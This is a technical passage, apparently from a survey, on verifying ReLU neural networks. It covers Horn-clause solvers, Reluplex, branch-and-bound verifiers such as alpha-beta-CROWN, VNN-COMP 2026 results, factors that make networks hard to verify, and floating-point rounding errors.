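h₁ + h₂ − y = 0       (output layer)
y − 1 > 0             (query)
```

Adding the six lines, each with multiplier 1, gives the contradiction 0 > 0. The running totals are the interpolants. After the two input lines, the total is 1 − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, or x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. After the hidden layer, the inputs have cancelled and the total is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. After the output layer, it is y ≤ 1.

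The other three phase patterns have their own linear arguments:

| Active neurons | Why y > 1 is impossible | Formula for P₀ | Formula for P₁ | Formula for P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| h₂ only | y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1 | x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| Neither | Both neurons output 0, so y = 0 | true | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0 |
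| Both | x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ > 0 add up to 0 > 0 | true | false | false |
| All four combined | | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |

Rümmer gives two rules for combining the interpolants from the cases of a disjunction. If the disjunction is in A, the solver joins them with "or", because the combined interpolant has to cover the values from every case. If it is in B, the solver joins them with "and", because the combined interpolant has to rule out every case that could follow. The ReLUs come after P₀ and before P₁ and P₂, so the solver uses "and" in the P₀ column and "or" in the other two. The P₁ column simplifies to h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, because any values that satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0 also satisfy it.

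The last row of the table solves the clauses. Its formulas are looser than the square and the triangle of the earlier solution. P₀ is an infinite strip around the line x₁ = x₂, and P₁ is a half-plane that includes negative values, because the proof never used the fact that a ReLU output is at least 0. Rümmer considers leaving out unused facts in this way the main attraction of interpolants taken from proofs. Other interpolants exist, including the exact description of the hidden layer as two line segments, and Rümmer notes that an algorithm's success can depend strongly on which one the solver computes.

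### Abstraction refinement

Eldarica keeps a list of candidate formulas for each unknown predicate and describes the predicate using only the formulas on its list. This technique is known as predicate abstraction. The solver then repeats a cycle:

1. For each clause, check which candidates for the head follow from the body. Those candidates describe the values that the clause can contribute.
2. If no chain of clauses leads to false under these descriptions, stop. The descriptions form a solution.
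3. Otherwise, take a chain that does lead to false and give the conjunction of its constraints to an SMT solver.
4. If the conjunction is satisfiable, stop. The chain is a real derivation and the property fails.
5. If it is unsatisfiable, the chain is *spurious*, a result of the coarse descriptions. Compute a sequence of interpolants, add them to the lists and start again.

For the clauses for y ≤ 1, all lists are empty in the first round, so no candidate restricts P₀, P₁ or P₂, and each might hold for any numbers. In particular, P₂ might hold for y = 2, and a chain through all four clauses reaches false. The conjunction of the four constraints is the unfolded SMT query, which is unsatisfiable, so the chain is spurious. The solver then adds the interpolants in the last row of the table to the lists.

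In the second round, the input clause implies both inequalities for P₀. From these, the hidden-layer clause implies h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, and the output-layer clause then implies y ≤ 1. The query clause requires y > 1, so no chain of clauses leads to false, and the solver has a solution after one refinement.

The solver needs one more refinement with the phase-pattern encoding, which has a separate clause for each combination of phases. If the first spurious chain has only h₁ active, its interpolants are x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. These don't bound x₂ − x₁, so the chain with only h₂ active still reaches false. Refining that chain adds x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. The pattern with both neurons inactive then needs no refinement, because h₁ = h₂ = 0 satisfies the candidate h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.

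This reuse of candidates matters in larger networks. Even two hidden layers of 10 neurons each allow about a million chains, so the method is practical only if each refinement removes a great many of them.

### Property-directed reachability

*SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki, 2014) introduced Spacer, which uses Z3 for SMT solving and interpolation. Spacer extends IC3, an algorithm for checking hardware. For every predicate, it keeps an over-approximation, which includes all derivable values and possibly others, and an under-approximation, which includes only values it has already shown to be derivable.

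The search consists of queries, each of which asks whether a predicate can hold somewhere in a given bad region. There are three possible outcomes:

- The under-approximations of the predicates in the clause body are enough to reach the region. The solver adds the values it reached to the under-approximation of the head.
- Even the over-approximations in the body cannot reach the region. The solver blocks the region and computes an interpolant, which becomes part of the over-approximation. The interpolant usually excludes far more than the region itself.
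- The over-approximations reach the region but the under-approximations do not. The solver then works out which values of a body predicate would lead to the region and issues a new query about them.

For y ≤ 1, the search starts from the query clause with the bad region y > 1 and no information about any predicate:

| Step | Predicate | Bad region | Outcome | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P₂ | y > 1 | Open, depends on P₁ | |
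| 2 | P₁ | h₁ + h₂ > 1 | Open, depends on P₀ | |
| 3 | P₀ | x₁ − x₂ > 1 | Blocked by the input bounds | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 |
| 4 | P₁ | h₁ + h₂ > 1 | Still open if h₂ is active | |
| 5 | P₀ | x₂ − x₁ > 1 | Blocked by the input bounds | x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 |
| 6 | P₁ | h₁ + h₂ > 1 | Blocked in all four phase patterns | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 |
| 7 | P₂ | y > 1 | Blocked | y ≤ 1 |

The run ends with the same formulas as abstraction refinement, but it processes only one clause at a time and never builds the full unfolded query. An actual run may be shorter, because Z3 can rewrite the clauses before the search begins. Jiang (2026) turned such rewriting off in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* to keep the original predicates.

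Between steps 2 and 3, the SMT solver returns a single assignment, for example x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. Blocking only the point (2, 0) would leave infinitely many others. GPDR, an older algorithm in Z3, builds each new query from one such assignment, and Komuravelli and colleagues point out that it can issue queries forever in linear arithmetic.

Spacer enlarges the point to a region using *model-based projection*. Given an assignment, the projection removes the unwanted variables and returns a formula over the rest. The assignment satisfies this formula, and every point that satisfies it leads to the bad region. In the example, the assignment has h₁ active and h₂ inactive. Substituting h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0 into h₁ + h₂ > 1 gives x₁ − x₂ > 1, which covers every bad input with that phase pattern. Step 4 handles inputs with the opposite pattern.

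A projection can return only finitely many different formulas, however many assignments there are. Komuravelli and colleagues use this to prove that the search terminates for any fixed limit on derivation depth. Spacer may have to raise the limit repeatedly for recursive clauses, but in a feed-forward network every derivation of false passes through each layer once, so one sufficiently high limit covers them all. The algorithm therefore always finishes on such a network in principle, though it may take exponentially many steps.

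### Refuting y ≤ 0.5

Abstraction refinement refutes the stricter property in one round. The lists are empty, so a chain through all four clauses again reaches false. This time its constraints are jointly satisfiable, for example with the inputs 1 and 0 from the earlier derivation, so the chain is a real derivation of false and the property fails.

Spacer first goes backwards, with queries about y > 0.5, h₁ + h₂ > 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ > 0.5. The input clause permits x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the third region is reachable. The solver now builds under-approximations in the forward direction:

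```
P₀(x₁, x₂):  0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
P₁(h₁, h₂):  0 < h₁ ≤ 1 ∧ h₂ = 0
P₂(y):       0 < y ≤ 1
```

The formula for P₁ describes one of the two line segments that make up the hidden layer's exact values. Every value of y between 0 and 1 is derivable from it, including those above 0.5, so the query clause yields false. The solver does not need to examine the other phase patterns, whereas a proof of y ≤ 1 had to cover all four.

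### What other solvers add

Golem and Theta approach the same clauses differently. Jiang describes Golem's transition power abstraction, which over-approximates the combined effect of many loop steps and builds relations for long sequences from relations for shorter ones. This helps when an error appears only after thousands of iterations, but a feed-forward network has no repeated steps to combine. Theta first converts the clauses into a control-flow automaton, a graph of program locations and transitions, which its existing algorithms can analyse.

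Weiser and colleagues solve clauses by symbolic execution. Their method unfolds the clauses backwards from the query clause, much as in the derivation of the SMT query, and discards any clause that a more general one already covers. They found it surprisingly effective at proving programs correct, not only at finding errors.

*Flex* (Khan, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver written inside the proof assistant Lean. If a predicate does not depend on itself, the solver gives it the strongest possible formula, which only derivable values satisfy. For a network, these formulas describe exactly the values that each layer can produce, so all the difficulty is in the query clause, which requires showing that no possible output violates the safety property.

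### What these solvers lack for neural networks

These algorithms were designed for software. Komuravelli and colleagues tested Spacer on 2,908 simplified programs with only Boolean variables and on 799 C programs. With a limit of 30 minutes per program, Spacer solved 758 of the C programs, compared with 754 for GPDR, and was faster on most of them. The limits described below are inferred from how the algorithms work, and measurements on networks could turn out better or worse.

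Tools built for ReLU networks begin by computing bounds on each neuron. If a neuron's input always lies between 0.2 and 3, for example, the neuron is always active, and the tool can ignore the inactive case. Spacer's published rules contain no such step. Z3 receives each ReLU as an ordinary disjunction, and if one case is impossible, the SMT solver must derive that during its search.

The SMT solver also determines the order in which cases are split. Rümmer explains that interpolating SMT solvers combine a SAT solver, which handles the logical structure, with a theory solver, which handles only conjunctions of inequalities. For a layer of 50 neurons, the theory solver could have to check up to 2⁵⁰ conjunctions. The SAT solver rules out many of them by using contradictions already found, but it does so without information about which neurons influence the output most. Model-based projection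 has a similar weakness. Komuravelli, Bjørner and colleagues note in *Compositional Verification of Procedural Programs using Horn Clauses over Integers and Arrays* (2015) that a projection can be easy to compute for a single assignment while the number of different projections is exponential.

The interpolants can become unwieldy. For a 50-neuron layer, an interpolant can be a formula over 50 variables. The example with |x₁ − x₂| is an easy case. Its formula h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 is the postcondition y ≤ 1 with y replaced by h₁ + h₂, and the same substitution works for the last hidden layer of any network with an affine output layer. It isn't enough for an earlier layer, whose formula has to exclude all values that later layers could turn into a bad output, whatever their phases. Under Rümmer's rules, the interpolant for an earlier layer can combine "or" over the phase patterns before it with "and"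 over those after it.

Clause solvers don't use graphics processors. SMT solvers branch irregularly and compute with exact fractions, whereas graphics processors are fastest at applying the same approximate operation to many numbers at once. The 2025 solver competition ran on machines with an eight-core Intel processor and 30 GB of memory.

### How well the solvers perform

The results closest to the network problem come from the annual solver competition. The track for linear real arithmetic, which was still missing from CHC-COMP (2024), returned in 2025 with 274 benchmarks, all of them linear clauses over the reals, the class to which the clauses of a ReLU network belong. CHC-COMP (2025) lists four participants:

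| Solver | Solved, satisfiable | Solved, unsatisfiable | Total of 274 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golem | 203 | 29 | 232 |
| Eldarica | 97 | 17 | 114 |
| Theta | 73 | 18 | 91 |
| PCSat | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Golem solved twice as many problems as Eldarica in a quarter of the processor time. Ernst, Morales and Bajczi (2025) note in *2025 Extended Report* that nobody submitted Spacer, so the table does not show how it compares. They also note that the organisers accepted every answer as correct when ranking the solvers, despite knowing that some contradicted each other.

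A good score in this track is not evidence that a solver will do well on neural networks, because the competition groups its benchmarks by theory and clause shape, not by what the clauses encode. Ernst and colleagues describe a benchmark collection that has built up over the years without a clear record of which problems are interesting or what the right answers are.

Bajczi and Britikov (2026) kept the tracks and the benchmark set for the 2026 competition. In the preliminary results they announced in May, Eldarica was the clear overall winner among eight solvers, with Spacer running outside the ranking. A solver can win overall without winning on real arithmetic, which supplied fewer than 3 percent of the benchmarks in 2025. On about 20 problems, equal numbers of solvers answered "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". Jiang later found that the published answers wrongly counted one problem as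 satisfiable, based only on LoAT's result, although false can be derived from its clauses.

### Solving clauses with a language model

Jiang's solver, HornCraft, adds a large language model to Spacer. The model reads the clauses and proposes formulas, and an SMT solver checks each proposal before HornCraft uses it, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong verdict. The proposals include candidate invariants, which help to prove a property, and summaries of many derivation steps, which help to refute it.

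One of Jiang's examples is a loop that violates its assertion only after 1,000 iterations. A variable x grows by 2 per iteration for the first 500 and stays the same for the next 500. The language model generates a candidate relation for each half and formulas for the states in between. HornCraft verifies relations for 2, 4, 8 and more steps, builds the two 500-step relations from these, and then reaches the error in only two steps.

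Jiang tested HornCraft on 260 competition problems that Spacer had failed to solve in 30 minutes. Within the same time limit, HornCraft solved 228, proving 186 satisfiable and 42 unsatisfiable. Without the multi-step summaries, it solved 202, including 22 unsatisfiable problems. Each figure comes from a single run, and a language model's proposals vary between runs. The results also do not show how HornCraft compares with other solvers in general, because Jiang chose only problems that Spacer had failed to solve.

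All 260 problems use integer arithmetic, so the experiment does not measure performance on ReLU networks. The summaries would probably help little with those networks, since a derivation for a feed-forward network has only two more steps than the network has layers. Proposed invariants could be more useful, because a solver can check a suggested formula for a hidden layer one clause at a time. But the right formula for a hidden layer depends on thousands of trained weights, whereas the pattern of the loop in Jiang's example is visible in a few lines of code.

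## SMT-based and branch-and-bound verifiers for ReLU networks, and their scaling limits

ReLU verifiers do not need a formula for every layer, but the number of possible phase combinations still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Most of the progress since 2017 has come from ruling out many combinations at once.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the permitted inputs and the bad outputs. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. It is NP-hard because a verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or not c".

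The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If the three parts of a condition have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

```
g = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)
```

This gives 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if all three are false. The network then adds up the results, and the sum equals the number of conditions only if every condition holds.

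The inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the network also has to reject values such as 0.5. One way is to compute t = x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The inputs that give the full sum and make every t equal 0 are exactly the solutions of the 3-SAT problem.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks can exist only if P = NP. NP-completeness does not determine how long the worst case takes, and it implies little about the networks people train. Proofs are also harder to obtain than counterexamples, since nobody knows whether every true property has a short proof.

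### Reluplex: repair first, split late

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. When a value is out of bounds, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other variables so the equations still hold. It stops when every value is within bounds, or when no adjustment can help, which proves the constraints contradict each other.

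Simplex cannot handle a ReLU, and an ordinary SMT encoding uses the SAT solver to choose between the ReLU's two linear cases. Katz and colleagues instead gave each neuron two variables, its sum z and its output h, and allowed the algorithm to violate h = ReLU(z) temporarily. The algorithm then repairs these violations much as simplex repairs out-of-bounds values.

The network for |x₁ − x₂| shows the idea. To refute y ≤ 0.5, the algorithm could look for an output of at least 0.6:

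| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.6 |
| Raise y and h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | h₁ differs from ReLU(z₁) |
| Raise z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | z₁ differs from x₁ − x₂ |
| Raise x₁, which lowers z₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Nothing |

The search ends with the counterexample x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, without ever choosing a phase for either neuron.

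Repairs can undo one another, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and, after five, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which can determine whether a neuron is active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons was enough to determine the state of all the others.

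The verifier uses floating-point numbers because calculating with exact fractions is at least ten times slower. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, but this does not guarantee correct answers.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query checked whether an output could reach a given value, with a time limit of four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, while CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

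Z3's failure suggests that the clause approach might also struggle, because Spacer relies on Z3. However, the test did not measure Spacer, which sends Z3 smaller queries about one clause at a time, and it used a version of Z3 from 2017 or earlier.

The main experiment used the full set of ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Reluplex took 28,156 seconds to prove the head-on property for 42 networks, about 11 minutes each. Another property sets an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 2.7 hours each and timed out on four. Of six further properties, each concerning one network, five took between 19,355 and 180,288 seconds (roughly 5 to 50 hours) and the sixth timed out.

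Advocates of the clause approach have quoted about 50,000 seconds to verify one property, but no entry in the Reluplex results has this value. The figure is a plausible order of magnitude for the single-network properties, but it is about 75 times the average for the head-on property. It also reflects the state of the art in 2017, and current tools verify the same properties in seconds.

### How tighter bounds save splits

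Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute bounds that can determine a neuron's phase. In the example, it bounds z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1, which leaves both phases undetermined, and bounding h₁ and h₂ separately proves only y ≤ 2.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, presented a verifier named Planet that uses tighter, linear bounds. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output h of the neuron satisfies

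```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)
```

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. For l = −1 and u = 1, the third one becomes h ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both neurons gives

```
y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1
```

The inputs cancel, which proves y ≤ 1 without any split.

The triangles are too loose to prove some true properties. For example, y ≤ x₁ + x₂ is true because the distance between two non-negative numbers is at most their sum. But the triangles also allow x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 0.5, which gives y = 1 and appears to violate the property.

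The verifier must now split on a neuron, say the first. If it is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂, so z₂ cannot be positive and h₂ = 0. The output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ + x₂. If the first neuron is inactive, then x₂ ≥ x₁ and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most x₁ + x₂. One split therefore fixes the state of both neurons and proves the property. *Branch and bound* alternates in this way between computing bounds and splitting the cases that the bounds leave open.

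A tool with only interval bounds needs more splits. Suppose that it keeps both input ranges at 0 to 1 throughout and uses exact linear reasoning only after fixing every phase:

| Bounds | Splits to prove y ≤ 1 | Splits to prove y ≤ x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 3 |
| Triangles | 0 | 1 |

The interval method makes three splits and examines all four phase patterns for the second property, so its bounds don't reduce the number of cases. The difference is much greater in larger networks, because each further level of splits can double the number of cases.

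Planet also uses the triangles to tighten the bounds. For each neuron, it computes the smallest and largest values that the triangles and the property allow. The new bounds give narrower triangles, so Planet can repeat the step.

Ehlers tested whether these constraints would help other solvers on 500 problems about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Without the constraints, both Yices and Gurobi were too slow for practical use. With them, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most problems, and Yices improved but remained slower. Much of the benefit therefore came from the constraints rather than Planet's search.

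One could add the same inequalities to the Horn clauses for a network's layers. Every value the network can produce satisfies them, so they would not change whether false is derivable. They would give the underlying SMT solver bounds it otherwise has to work out during its search.

### Learning from failed branches

Planet uses a SAT solver to choose the phases. After each choice, it checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with the linear constraints. If not, the SAT solver records a *conflict clause*, a statement in propositional logic that rules out the failed combination. In the example, both neurons cannot be active, so the clause is "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive". In a larger network, this clause would rule out the combination whatever the phases of the other neurons.

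Short conflict clauses exclude more cases than long ones. Planet shortens its clauses by relaxing the constraints for the chosen phases and finding a smaller group that already causes the contradiction. SAT solvers have long used this kind of search, called conflict-driven clause learning.

Marabou, a later verifier from the group behind Reluplex, uses branch and bound and prioritizes splitting on neurons that strongly affect the output. *DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds clause learning to Marabou. In one case, on a digit-recognition network with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou explored 179 states and the version with clause learning explored 17.

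The new version helped more with true properties than with false ones. On ACAS Xu, with a 30-minute limit, it proved 47 more properties than Marabou and refuted 2 more. On the digit networks, it proved 4 more but refuted 6 fewer. Liu and colleagues explain that it stays in a branch with no counterexample until it has proved that none exists there, while Marabou's parallel threads cover more of the search space.

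NeuralSAT also combines clause learning with an arithmetic solver. It is designed like an SMT solver such as Z3, but its arithmetic solver computes over-approximate bounds for the network. It finishes a branch as soon as the bounds exclude every bad output. Its developers state in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) that it needs no tuning for individual problems. NeuralSAT's results suggest that the SMT design did not hold Z3 back on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues blamed the general solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs.

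### Bound propagation on graphics processors

α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads, combines branch and bound with a faster way to compute linear bounds. It starts from the output and works backwards. In the example, it would replace h₁ and h₂ in y = h₁ + h₂ by their linear upper bounds, and then z₁ and z₂ by their formulas in x₁ and x₂. This is the calculation that proved y ≤ 1 above. For a large network it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can carry out for many branches at the same time.

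The α and β in α,β-CROWN are numbers that the tool adjusts to improve the bounds. The first, α, is the slope of a lower bound on a neuron's output. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz lies on or below ReLU(z), so h ≥ αz is a valid bound. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, making small changes that improve the final bound.

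The second, β, accounts for a split. Suppose the first neuron is active, so that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. To bound z₂ = x₂ − x₁ from above in this branch, the verifier can add β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0, because the added term is never negative. The upper bound is 1 when β = 0 and falls to 0 when β = 1, because the two expressions then cancel, which shows that the second neuron is inactive. The multipliers in Farkas' lemma, from which clause solvers obtain interpolants, work in the same way.

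α,β-CROWN also derives extra linear constraints, or cutting planes, that exclude impossible combinations. For smaller networks, it can pass an exact encoding to an optimiser such as Gurobi, together with the bounds it has already computed.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others are scored in proportion. A tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network, but a tool that reports that a property holds does not yet have to supply a proof.

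Ladner and colleagues report these results for the first four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry:

| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

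Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck uses many of the same techniques as the winner, including adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks to penalties. Its correct answers alone would have earned it about 1,866 points and third place. The penalties matter for safety work, though, because a verifier is useful only if people can rely on its answers.

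SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The difference gives a rough idea of how much branching adds, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and NeuralSAT solved 183. The last six problems correspond to the six single-network properties from the Reluplex experiment. Ladner and colleagues identify the problems only by number, so the following table assumes that they are in the original order, which fits the pattern of results:

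| Property | Result | Reluplex, 2017 (seconds) | Vibecheck, 2026 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Holds | 19,355 | 5.86 |
| 6 | Holds | 180,288 | 8.40 |
| 7 | Fails | Timed out | 1.53 |
| 8 | Fails | 40,102 | 1.25 |
| 9 | Holds | 99,634 | 4.77 |
| 10 | Holds | 19,944 | 4.57 |

Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since Vibecheck ran on a cloud machine with a graphics processor. Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex could neither prove nor refute it, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

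Another benchmark turns 3-SAT problems into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. It has 50 problems with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables. The verifiers α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100. NNV found a counterexample for each of the 50 problems that have one but could not prove any of the others. NP-completeness evidently does not make every problem of this size hard, even though 100 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false.

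The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NeuralSAT |
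|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 137 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 63 |

The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. They contain softmax and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The percentages also depend on how people chose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, left out problems that simple bound propagation could solve.

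The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and no other tool contradicted it. This is weak confirmation, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof could go unnoticed. ACT had ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples across the main track.

For ReLU networks, the number of phases left undecided after the initial bounds is a better guide to verification difficulty than the number of neurons. If the bounds settle all but 20 of a million neurons, at most 2²⁰ phase combinations remain, or about a million. If they settle none in a network of 300 neurons, up to 2³⁰⁰ can remain.

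The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, a neuron that receives z is always active and outputs z. One could replace it by two neurons and compute

```
z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)
```

The result is the same, but both new neurons can now be active or inactive. Li and Nguyen applied their method to problems from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu, and gave the verifiers three times as long for the rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 original and rewritten problems, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

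The number of inputs matters because a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting on neurons. In a small enough region, most neurons stay in one phase. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 regions, but doing the same with 3,072 inputs produces 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT therefore divides the inputs on smaller problems and splits on neurons in larger ReLU networks. The lattice networks also have few inputs, which helps explain why five tools solved every problem about them, even though some have tens of millions of parameters.

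The size of the input region can affect verification time as much as the network does. Ehlers tested whether noise could make a digit classifier mistake a 3 for a 4. When each pixel could change by up to 8 percent of the intensity range, the verifier Planet proved in under two minutes that this was impossible. At 12 percent, with the same network and image, it had not returned a result after four hours. A wider input range loosens the bounds on every neuron and leaves more phases undecided.

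Training also has a large effect. *Certified training* makes a network easier to verify by including computed bounds in the quantity that training optimises. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way for another benchmark in the competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness problems per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Every problem asks whether the classification of an image stays correct when each pixel changes by at most a given amount, the radius. Ladner and colleagues list the results:

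| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 236 (2.36%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 401 (4.01%) |

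Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 (about 5 percent) timed out. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. Extra neurons add work only if their phases stay undecided, and training for a larger radius probably leaves fewer undecided.

Part of the gap between the two radii arises because a network that misclassifies the unchanged image fails the property immediately, which happens much more often with the less accurate networks. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rates for the wide CIFAR-10 networks are about 16.8 percent at 2/255 and 2.3 percent at 8/255, still a sevenfold difference. The 8/255 network is easier to verify but misclassifies 42 percent of unchanged images.

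For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these problems across the range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

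## Floating-point code: what general-purpose verifiers achieve on neural networks

The proofs so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. A deployed network is a program that usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, or *floats*, and rounds after almost every step. General-purpose software verifiers can analyse this program directly, including its rounding, but they rarely succeed on anything larger than a single layer or a very small network.

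### How rounding can break a proof

A 32-bit float has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. Large floats are therefore far apart, with a gap of 8 between neighbours around 100 million.

Bollig's three-neuron network computes the larger of two inputs:

```
output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)
```

Over the real numbers, the output is never below x₁. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −100,000,000, the first sum is 100,000,001, which rounds to 100,000,000. The network then computes 100,000,000 + 0 − 100,000,000 = 0, although the larger input is 1. The property also fails for ordinary inputs, but by much less. With x₁ = 0.00000003 and x₂ = −1, the first sum rounds to 1 and the output is again 0.

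For the |x₁ − x₂| network, y ≤ 1 still holds in floating-point arithmetic when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Their exact difference is at most 1, and rounding cannot push it past 1 because 1 is itself a float. One of the two neurons outputs 0, so the final addition is exact. More generally, a proof over the reals carries over to floating-point code if it leaves a margin larger than the total rounding error, but that error must be bounded separately.

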